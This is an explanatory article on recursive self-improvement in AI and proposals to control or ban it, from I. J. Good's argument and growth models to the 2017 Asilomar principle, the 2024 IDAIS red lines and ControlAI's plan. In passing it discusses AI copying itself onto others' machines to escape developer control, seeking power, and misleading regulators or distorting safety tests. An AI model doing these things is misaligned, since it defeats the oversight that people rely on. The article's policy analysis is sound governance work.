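# Recursive self-improvement in AI: from the 2017 Asilomar principle to proposed bans

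## What recursive self-improvement is and how rules about it differ

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. The idea was theoretical for most of its history. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and make training data for the next models, and people disagree about what rules should apply to this work. In 2017, participants in a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference at Asilomar, California, called for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve themselves. From 2024, some scientists' statements and advocacy plans went further and called for prohibition, though many of the texts described as bans would allow the activity with approval.

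Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that AI abilities could grow faster than society can adapt to them, that people could lose control of the systems, and that a state or company with a lead could escape the checks others place on it. The group of 22, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also expects faster progress to bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. A rule that slows the work would also delay these benefits.

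### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the paragraph that Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, this machine would design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Quotations often omit this proviso, but it appears in a book extract on Bookmate,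 an e-book service.

Chalmers, a philosopher, restated Good's argument as a chain of premises. The first is that someone will build AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second is that, if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which needs something like what Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Chalmers also added the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, including disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A ban that worked would be a defeater, so Good's argument, even if sound, does not make the outcome inevitable.

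The argument also lacks a timescale. If each machine took twice as long to design as the one before, machines would keep getting better, but nobody would call it an explosion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made this the central problem and explained it using the first man-made self-sustaining fission reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If k is below one, a reaction dies away. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to shut it down. It was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediately released neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

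Yudkowsky then gave arguments for different values of the corresponding number for AI. It could be well below one if the easy discoveries run out and each further gain requires exponentially more computing. It could be close to one, since the world economy, which is also full of clever agents who reinvest what they earn, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Or it could be far above one, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. These arguments don't include any measurements. Economists have since tried to measure the effect, which requires a more exact account of what is improving what.

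### A program that rewrites itself, or a laboratory

On one reading, Good describes a single program that examines its own code, installs an improvement and starts again from the improved version. Yudkowsky's fastest scenario includes such a system, which could also buy or steal access to more hardware.

In the other reading, the improvement happens through a laboratory's work. A company produces a model with a training run, which can last three months or more, and a great deal of other work, such as choosing data, writing code, testing ideas on small models and looking for faults. AI systems take over a share of this work, the next model does it better, and the share grows. No program has to modify its own code. Chan and colleagues describe this second loop, which is the one AI companies are building. A law against software that modifies itself might not restrict it at all.

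The laboratory's loop also comes in degrees. Take the job of finding a better mix of training data:

- **Assistance.** A researcher picks the question, an AI system writes the code or goes through the papers, and the researcher judges the result. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote in 2025, described the systems of that time in roughly these terms.
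- **Automation under human direction.** The researcher sets a goal and a budget. AI agents plan the experiments, run them and report back, and a person decides whether the new mix goes into the next model.
- **Full autonomy.** AI systems choose the question, do the work and start the next training run, and the process needs no human decision along the way.

Full automation, in which AI does all the work of developing AI, is easily confused with full autonomy, in which AI also makes the decisions. Forethought uses the term ASARA for systems that could handle the entire development cycle, from framing research questions to testing the finished product. A company could own such systems and still require a manager to approve each training run. The growth models below concern automation, while a rule that requires human approval concerns autonomy.

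Self-replication differs from self-improvement because the system makes a working copy of itself that is no better than the original. Copies can still contribute to recursive self-improvement, because a thousand automated researchers do more work than one. But each copy needs hardware, so copying soon adds nothing in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. A system that copied itself onto other people's machines would escape both that limit and its developer's control without becoming more capable. A ban on self-replication therefore guards mainly against escape and does little to slow a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI.

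### When the loop speeds up

Economists who study innovation have a standard formula for research that builds on its own results. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in their supplementary material, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same equation. Let S stand for software quality, roughly how much useful work AI software gets out of given hardware, and let R stand for research effort. Then:

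growth rate of S ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up growth. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate from the same effort by about a quarter. If a fixed number of people do the research, each doubling therefore takes about 1.3 times as long as the last.

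Now let AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so R rises in step with S, and the growth rate goes as S^(λ−β). Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before:

- With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 the factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, and progress accelerates.
- With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6 the factor is 2^(0.1), or about 1.07, and progress slows.

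If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes a little over six months in the accelerating case and nearly two years in the slowing case. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, or the returns to research effort. r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The loop accelerates if r is above one, holds a steady pace if r is one, and slows if r is below one.

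The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so the ratio alone does not determine it. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a ratio of 1.39. With these values, each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The earlier accelerating example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, has a ratio of 1.25, which is not much lower. But from the same start, it would need about five years and a ten-billion-fold improvement in software to reach that speed. Physical limits must eventually push r below one, and nobody knows how far off they are. A ratio above one could therefore lead to an explosion, or to a mild acceleration that ends before progress becomes much faster.

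Researchers have estimated r for several fields. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil and colleagues, studied chess programs and four other kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, adopted a ratio of 1.25 based on that work. Ho and Whitfill produced further estimates in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Tadepalli, collected the published figures and added a new one.

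| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Reinforcement learning | not given | 0.46–3.67 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software | not given | 1–4 | Forethought |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

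Most central estimates of r are above one, but most of the ranges include values below it. Chess, the field with the best data in Erdil and colleagues' survey, has a low estimate. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is their most relevant and their highest, but it comes from years in which hardware grew quickly alongside software, so some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on the extra hardware. Chan and colleagues say that this would bias r upward for a loop on fixed hardware. They also list errors in the other direction, since most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The evidence makes an accelerating loop a serious possibility, but it cannot show that full automation would lead to one.

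The simple formula also leaves out experiments, training time and hardware progress. Researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to run AI systems. It is unknown whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Long training runs also take time, however clever the researchers are. Hardware, meanwhile, does not stay fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, separate the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. Those loops are slower because they depend on factories, but a rule limited to software research would not cover them.

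Tadepalli dropped the assumption that AI does all the research. In this model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and AI progress has two parts: capability, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the fixed hardware has to be divided among more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the threshold of one, though efficiency only barely. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability.

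In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and progress can still accelerate without limit. If that is roughly right, a rule that applies only to full autonomy could take effect after the speed-up has begun.

### Five questions to put to each text

Proposals about recursive self-improvement differ in ways that a headline hides. Five questions bring out the differences.

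1. **What does the text cover?** It might be programs that rewrite themselves, AI systems that do AI research, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some texts apply only above a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will act.
2. **Which act does it restrict?** A developer can build a system, use it internally or release it to the public. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use AI research systems internally first, so a rule about release alone could miss the whole loop.
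3. **What exception exists?** A regulator's approval is one. An exemption for safety research is another.
4. **What would lift the rule?** An exception lets one case through and leaves the rule standing. A lifting condition, such as an expiry date or a finding that the technology is safe, ends the rule for everyone.
5. **Who must obey?** An open letter binds nobody. A company's policy binds that company until it changes the policy. A statute binds everyone within a country's jurisdiction, and a treaty binds the states that join it, which must then control their own developers.

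The answers to the second, third and fourth questions sort the texts into three kinds of rule. The example clauses here are invented.

**Control measures** allow an activity subject to safeguards such as testing, monitoring, security and human approval. One such rule might read, "A developer may use AI systems to do AI research if it records their work, tests each new model before using it, and can halt the work at any time."

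**A conditional prohibition** forbids an activity unless someone meets a stated condition. For example, a rule could forbid developers to begin a training run that an AI system has designed unless the national regulator has approved that run.

**A flat prohibition** forbids an activity and provides no way to get approval for it. An example is "No one may use an AI system to design or train a more capable AI system."

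"You may, provided that" and "you may not, unless" can be logically equivalent, but in practice they differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the control measures, a developer with its safeguards in place can proceed without asking anyone. Under the conditional prohibition, the developer must make the case for a training run and wait for the regulator's approval before starting it. That wait could slow the loop. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that AI cannot take over become the bottleneck, and reserving a decision for people by law deliberately creates such a task. The effect would disappear if officials routinely approved everything.

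How hard a rule's condition is to meet matters as much as its wording. A clause that forbids a system until its developer proves it safe is worded as a conditional rule, but it works as a ban for as long as nobody knows how to produce that proof.

A narrow definition has the opposite effect. If the flat prohibition above included the words "without human direction", it would still have no approval route, but a developer could comply by putting a person in charge of the process. Without those words, the clause would forbid an engineer to use a coding assistant on the next model. Most of the practical difficulty of a ban is in deciding where to draw the line between these two versions. The term "red line" means a limit on AI behaviour or use that nobody is ever meant to cross, but it doesn't specify where a text sets that limit.

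## 2017: the Asilomar principle asks for strict controls

FLI held its Asilomar conference, Beneficial AI 2017, in January of that year, and the participants agreed on 23 principles for AI development. Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement.

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme and attendees. The event began with a two-day workshop. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told IEEE Spectrum that all 37 research teams that had received FLI's first grants presented their work there. The main conference followed, with AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and philosophers, as well as speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, attended, as did Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever. FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017)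 lists Sam Altman as president of the investment firm Y Combinator and co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, as a research scientist at OpenAI.

### Drafting the principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began before the meeting by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listing the views they found on how to manage the technology, and drafting principles where those views overlapped. They sent the draft to participants and revised it heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups improved some of the principles, added others, and wrote competing versions of several. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

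The 90% figure comes from FLI and applies to each principle separately, so it does not show how many people supported the whole list. A threshold that high also favours wording that hardly anyone objects to, which can easily be achieved by leaving out contentious details. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would start discussion and provide "aspirational goals". They did not present them as a set of rules.

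### The wording of Principle 22

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is a single sentence that begins "AI systems designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate". The words "designed to" make its scope depend on the developer's purpose. The principle clearly covers a program built to rewrite its own code. It fits the laboratory loop less well, because a company can sell a model to programmers as a coding assistant while also using it to build the next model, and could truthfully say that it designed the model to write code. The wording also leaves out a model that turns out to be able to copy itself without anyone having intended this, even though its developer would be less prepared for it.

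The next phrase narrows the scope to systems that do this "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Quality refers to self-improvement and quantity to self-replication. A program that tunes its own settings and soon runs out of gains would not count. "Could" requires only a possibility, and the published estimates leave an accelerating loop possible, so a cautious reader would apply the principle to any laboratory about to automate all of its research. But the principle gives no number for "rapidly", so a company that expected only a mild acceleration could argue that the principle did not apply to it.

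Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Most of the principles use "should", and the only others with "must" are Principle 13, on personal data and liberty, and Principle 21, on risks. But this principle doesn't list any measures. It also doesn't specify who decides whether they are strict enough, or whether they apply before someone builds the system or only before someone releases it. A developer who kept a log of what the system did could claim to comply, and so could one who ran it on disconnected computers with outside inspectors in the room.

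"Strict" can also be read broadly. Someone who believed that nobody knew how to control a self-improving system could sign Principle 22 and conclude that nobody should build one yet. The text does not rule this out, so a signer could later support a conditional prohibition without renouncing the principle.

Principle 22 covers systems built to improve or copy themselves quickly, and it sets no measured capability threshold. It applies to the systems and names no particular act, so it could apply to building, internal use and release. It forbids nothing, so it has no exceptions and needs none. It also has no expiry date and no conditions for lifting it. The principle is not binding on anyone, and it calls for control measures but leaves others to write them.

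### The principles around it

Principle 22 is one of five under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Under another of the five, Principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities, because there is no consensus. This matters for self-improvement because an intelligence explosion is possible only if those limits are high. Someone who assumed that AI would level off near human ability could ignore Principle 22.

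Even those who signed interpreted Principle 19 differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it as a scientist but that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared AI safety to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case by default, and wanted people to assume that AI would become as capable as possible. Both men could sign because the principle only required them to avoid an assumption, without committing to a forecast.

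Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to a risk's expected impact, which combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. How much preparation the principle requires therefore depends on the reader's estimate of the risk. A reader who gave an intelligence explosion a one-in-a-million chance could accept modest preparations, while one who put it at one in ten could demand enormous ones.

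Principle 23 comes closest to a prohibition. Under it, developers should build superintelligence "only" to serve ethical ideals that many people share and to benefit everyone, rather than a single state or organisation. The word "only" implies a ban unless this condition is met, but the condition concerns the developer's purpose and does not mention safety. A company with good aims could meet it without knowing how to control its system. The principle also doesn't name anyone to judge those aims, so each developer can declare its own good enough. In 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with safety as one of the conditions for lifting it.

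Principle 16, from the section on ethics and values, bears on full autonomy. Under it, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, but it does not limit how much they can delegate. If a company's managers decided to let AI systems start training runs without asking them, they would be making a choice that the principle leaves to humans.

### Why controls seemed enough

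The most famous AI system at the time was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, recounts that DeepMind revealed in January 2016 that the program had beaten the European champion. A few months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Leading researchers had expected this to take another ten years. Two weeks before the announcement, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. This was good evidence that experts could misjudge the pace of AI. But AlphaGo only played Go, people had to do the research for any better version, and the models that now write much of their developers' code were still years away.

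According to Conn, one workshop session at Asilomar had talks on verification and on how a program could modify itself safely, followed by a panel on whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". (A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) The organisers treated it as uncertain whether a takeoff would happen at all, since "no takeoff" was one of the options. The talks on safe self-modification also suggest that at least some participants were thinking of a single program that rewrites itself, which would explain why "designed to" seemed a natural way to describe the danger.

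At the main conference, a panel of nine on superintelligence discussed the consequences. Metz writes that the panellists, asked in turn whether superintelligence was possible, each answered "yes" until Musk said "no" and got a knowing laugh. They disagreed about how the change would feel. Musk, quoted by Big Think, thought an AI as smart as the smartest human would surpass that level in a "matter of days". Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, expected people to argue about whether human-level AI had arrived and to realise, after the argument subsided, that it had existed for a few years.

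The best argument for early action came from Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, who said that hearing superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away should reassure people only if they know how long it takes to build it safely. Principle 22 sets no deadline for its controls, but if Musk was right about the speed, they would have to be ready before the system was, because there would be no time to design them afterwards.

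Some panellists wanted more than Principle 22 requires. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* includes a rough transcription in which Hassabis suggests that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols. They might even agree that they had to verify their systems and that this would take three years, which he thought would be good. Because that delay would have had a condition attached, it would have been closer to a conditional prohibition than to Principle 22. But he was describing a voluntary agreement among laboratories, and he expected coordination to be difficult, especially between governments.

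In the same transcription, Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and author of a well-known book on superintelligence, said that it would be great if progress were slow, but that he found it hard to see how it could be, given the advantages of getting there first. He thought the most promising option was to ensure that the leading developer had a big enough lead to slow down for a few months at the critical point. His doubt about a slowdown does not depend on the danger being remote, so it applies equally to later proposals for a ban. Competition also creates a problem for controls, because any control that takes time reduces the leader's advantage.

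Away from the panels, self-improvement was a minor subject. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) interviewed nine signers about the principles, and the extracts published with its account of the drafting cover human values, prosperity, privacy, weapons and the importance of AI in general, but not Principle 22. FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 13 posts. None of their titles mentions self-improvement, although one is about whether people can prepare properly for superintelligent AI.

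In 2018 Hassabis was still talking in terms of decades, and he told Metz that people should use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for when things got serious. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had also been at Asilomar, went further. At an Amazon conference that spring, he said that among AI scientists the idea of starting to worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". With opinion this divided, a ban would have had little chance of reaching 90% support. A demand for strict but unspecified measures could reach that level because sceptics lost nothing by supporting it, since nobody would have to take the measures if such systems never arrived.

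The principle also placed no burden on the laboratories at the time, and several of their leaders signed. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Jeff Dean of Google, and Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, among the signers, and claims endorsements from research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. Altman, Amodei and Sutskever attended the conference, but none of them is among the eleven people named in that announcement. They may still have been among the more than 3,800 others who had signed by then.

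### The other Asilomar meeting

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They had already agreed to a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. At the meeting they replaced it with graded containment, under which most work could go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Since 2017, proposals about self-improving AI have moved in the opposite direction, from controls towards prohibition.

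One reason for the difference is that the biologists could already carry out the experiments that worried them. They had work to stop, and a reason to resume it once they had agreed on precautions. In 2017 nobody could build the kind of system that Principle 22 describes, so a moratorium would have had nothing to stop.

The biologists' precautions were also more specific. Graded containment lets a scientist match an experiment to a level that has its own set of physical and biological barriers. Principle 22 also allows work to proceed with precautions, but it specifies no levels or barriers. The 1975 meeting is therefore a good precedent for lifting a halt once experts know which precautions a given experiment needs. It gives much less support for relying on a general promise of strict controls made before anyone has seen the danger.

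### From signatures to resolutions

The number of signatories grew quickly. GeekWire counted more than 800 when FLI released the principles, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported more than 1,500 by 31 January. The total eventually reached 5,720.

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended FLI's earlier conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. He gave his reasons in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). The principles call for transparency in only two cases, when AI causes harm and when it takes part in a judicial decision, and Hibbard thought this far too narrow. He argued that advanced AI would affect people in ways too subtle for them to notice, so the public needed to know what every such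 system was for and how it worked. Otherwise, he wrote, people would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and settle their ambiguities fairly, and such trust had gone wrong many times in history.

Hibbard expected two objections to openness. The first was that publishing methods would help malicious people build dangerous AI. He replied that respectable companies also hide bad conduct in secret software, as Volkswagen had done with its emissions. He argued that governments could find malicious developers by their heavy use of processors, bandwidth and electricity and by their need for data about the world. He also cited Andrew Ng of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who said that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. The second objection was that openness would sacrifice a competitive advantage, and Hibbard answered that the stakes for humanity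 were higher.

Hibbard did not discuss Principle 22, but his criticism applies especially to it. Developers use automated research systems internally first, and outsiders cannot tell whether the controls are strict on a system they do not know exists. His remedy, publishing the methods, is less convincing here than his criticism. In a self-improvement loop the methods themselves improve, and a year's lead could be a large advantage, so publishing them might spread the loop to more developers. An inspector who could see the methods without publishing them would address much of Hibbard's concern at less risk, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

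The principles' main official success came in California. State Assembly member Kevin Kiley, who told Techwire that advances in AI would shake the foundations of nearly every area of policy, introduced a resolution endorsing all 23 principles. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly passed it on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August. The resolution expressed the Legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The Future of Life Institute called this historic but acknowledged that the principles do not set enforceable policies.

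In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a new version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *ACR 96* (2023), calls it "virtually identical" to the first and says the principles are no less relevant than in 2017. No organisation registered support or opposition. The resolution reproduces Principle 22 word for word but does not define "strict" or name an agency to define it. It lists image recognition, translation, autonomous vehicles and learning games from scratch among AI's achievements, but does not mention AI that writes software. According to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August, and nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, where it failed.

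In the six years between the conference and that vote, the principle gained thousands of signatures and a legislature's approval, but FLI's announcements and the two resolutions added no specific measures to it. AI companies began publishing their own safeguards in 2023. By then, FLI had stopped relying on general principles. In March of that year, it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

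## 2023 to 2024: the Beijing red line and A Narrow Path

FLI published its pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a public, verifiable six-month pause by every leading laboratory, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. None of the leading laboratories agreed to pause. The proposal also addressed the power of the next model rather than self-improvement, so companies could have complied while using GPT-4 for AI research.

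GPT-4 changed what some of the most senior people in the field expected. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists, signed the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, who with Bengio had pioneered the neural networks behind such models, left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. He said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. But outside testers who examined early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI found them ineffective at copying themselves without help, so the model was not evidence that AI could already escape or multiply.

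In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They recommended setting red lines and immediately shutting down any system that crossed them. They listed specific red lines at their next meeting.

### Five red lines

That meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts were the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao attended, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. So did the academy's founding and current chairmen, HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, and two governance specialists, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University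 of Toronto. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also lists Russell among the signatories.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists recalled how scientific and government cooperation had helped to avert nuclear war, and proposed red lines as a way for countries to coordinate again. They listed five and planned to add more at later meetings:

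- No AI should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".
- No AI should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
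- No AI should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The scientists wrote that the rule against AI systems copying or improving themselves also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". It therefore applies to AI systems that help a laboratory build their successors, a case that the Asilomar phrase "designed to" fitted badly. An AI that designed and trained its own successor would cross the red line, but one that built a much weaker system would not.

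Because the rule says "be able to", a system that could copy itself unaided would violate it even if it had never tried. A developer could respond by keeping the skill out of the model, or by denying the model access to the computers it would need. The scientists did not specify whether restricting access would be enough. If it is, the rule mostly requires good security; otherwise, it forbids any model that is good enough at AI research to build its equal, however securely its developer keeps it.

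### Whose approval counts

The rule prohibits self-improvement only without human approval and assistance, and the scientists did not specify which human must provide them. Suppose that AI agents choose the training data for a new model, write the code and propose a training run. An engineer at the company reads a one-page summary, approves the run and starts it. The approval is explicit, and starting the run is arguably assistance. The same engineer could approve fifty such runs a day without understanding any of them. If such approval is enough, every laboratory in 2024 presumably complied already, since its own staff decided what to train.

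On a stricter reading, "assistance" means more than pressing a button, since otherwise the word would add almost nothing to "approval". People would then have to keep doing some real part of the work, which would slow the loop, and a system could not continue if its developers withdrew their help. But the scientists did not say how much help is enough, and a company in a race would have a strong incentive to provide as little as possible.

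On either reading, the Beijing red line forbids full autonomy but permits a great deal of automation. A company could go through much of an intelligence explosion without crossing it, provided that a person kept approving the steps. The rule protects better against a system that starts to improve or copy itself without being asked, since nobody would have approved that.

The rule on deception supports this protection. An engineer who approves a training run relies on tests of the model, and the approval gives little protection if the model can distort the results.

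*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' summary, reduced the approval clause to the word "autonomously". It said the scientists advocated "prohibiting the development of AI systems that can autonomously replicate, improve", among other capabilities. A reader could easily take this for a flat ban. Silicon UK quoted the clause in full.

### How the scientists wanted to enforce the lines

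The Beijing scientists wanted governments to turn their statement into law. Today in the Markets quoted Bengio describing the red lines as ones "that governments around the world should impose". On the second day of the meeting, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, which is far from a promise to legislate.

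IDAIS asked governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Registration would let governments see which advanced systems existed in their territory and stop the dangerous ones. National regulators would then adopt matching rules against crossing the red lines. A country would have access to global markets only if its rules passed an international audit.

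The market condition is the only specific penalty for a country that refuses to take part. It would work well against a company that wants to sell its models abroad, but less well against research systems kept for internal use. Registration could catch those systems if the thresholds were low enough and companies reported honestly.

The scientists also put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. They suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, which are very different standards. A model that fails to copy itself in a hundred tests might still be able to, and nobody has a method for proving that a large language model can't. The scientists wanted methods for testing the red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. They also called on developers and government funders to spend at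 least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

### Venice and the safety case

At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the group turned the burden of proof into a procedure. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on frontier AI developers to show their national authorities that nothing they build or release would cross red lines like the ones from Beijing. Yao signed again, and Futurism also lists Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, as a signatory.

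Under the procedure, experts would set early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that suggest a model may be close to a red line. For automated AI research, one threshold might be the ability to carry out a week-long research project unaided. (This example is invented, since the scientists did not propose any figures.) Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release.

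Any human's approval satisfies the Beijing rule. In Venice, the scientists partly closed this gap by suggesting that states could require independent experts to approve a safety case before "further training or deployment". Requiring approval before further training would let the experts stop a model before its developer used it to build the next one. But this was only an option for states. In their short summary of the same framework, the scientists required a safety case before deployment, which could leave out systems that a company uses only internally.

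The procedure could also be much stricter in practice than it sounds. The same scientists wrote that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control such advanced AI. If so, no developer could produce an honest high-confidence safety case for a model near the red line, and requiring one would amount to a ban. A government that accepted weaker evidence would be running a licensing system. The text allows either approach, so its effect depends almost entirely on how demanding the reviewers are.

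The dialogues continued in Shanghai in July 2025, with Hinton and Yao again taking part. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes Shanghai as a meeting about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The call for international cooperation carried over from the earlier meetings. The one-line description of Shanghai does not mention red lines, the headline of the Beijing meeting, but it is too short to show that the scientists had given them up.

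### ControlAI's plan

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, a month after Venice. The paper went further than the scientists had. It took the risk of human extinction from AI as given and asked what would solve the problem for at least 20 years.

*A Narrow Path* proposed three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. In the second, international institutions would keep these limits from collapsing because of secret projects or rivalry between states. In the third, with superintelligence prevented, scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly and to build powerful AI that is safe by design.

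The first phase rests on four safety conditions:

1. No AIs improving AIs.
2. No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment.
3. No unbounded AIs, meaning systems for which nobody can make a sound case about whether they will use dangerous capabilities.
4. A limit on general intelligence, so that no AI reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

Under the first condition, no AI may have a major role in research or development that improves AI. The plan exempts minor help, so an engineer could still have an AI write a trivial function, or let GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typing errors. Having a language model train itself by adjusting its own parameters would be illegal.

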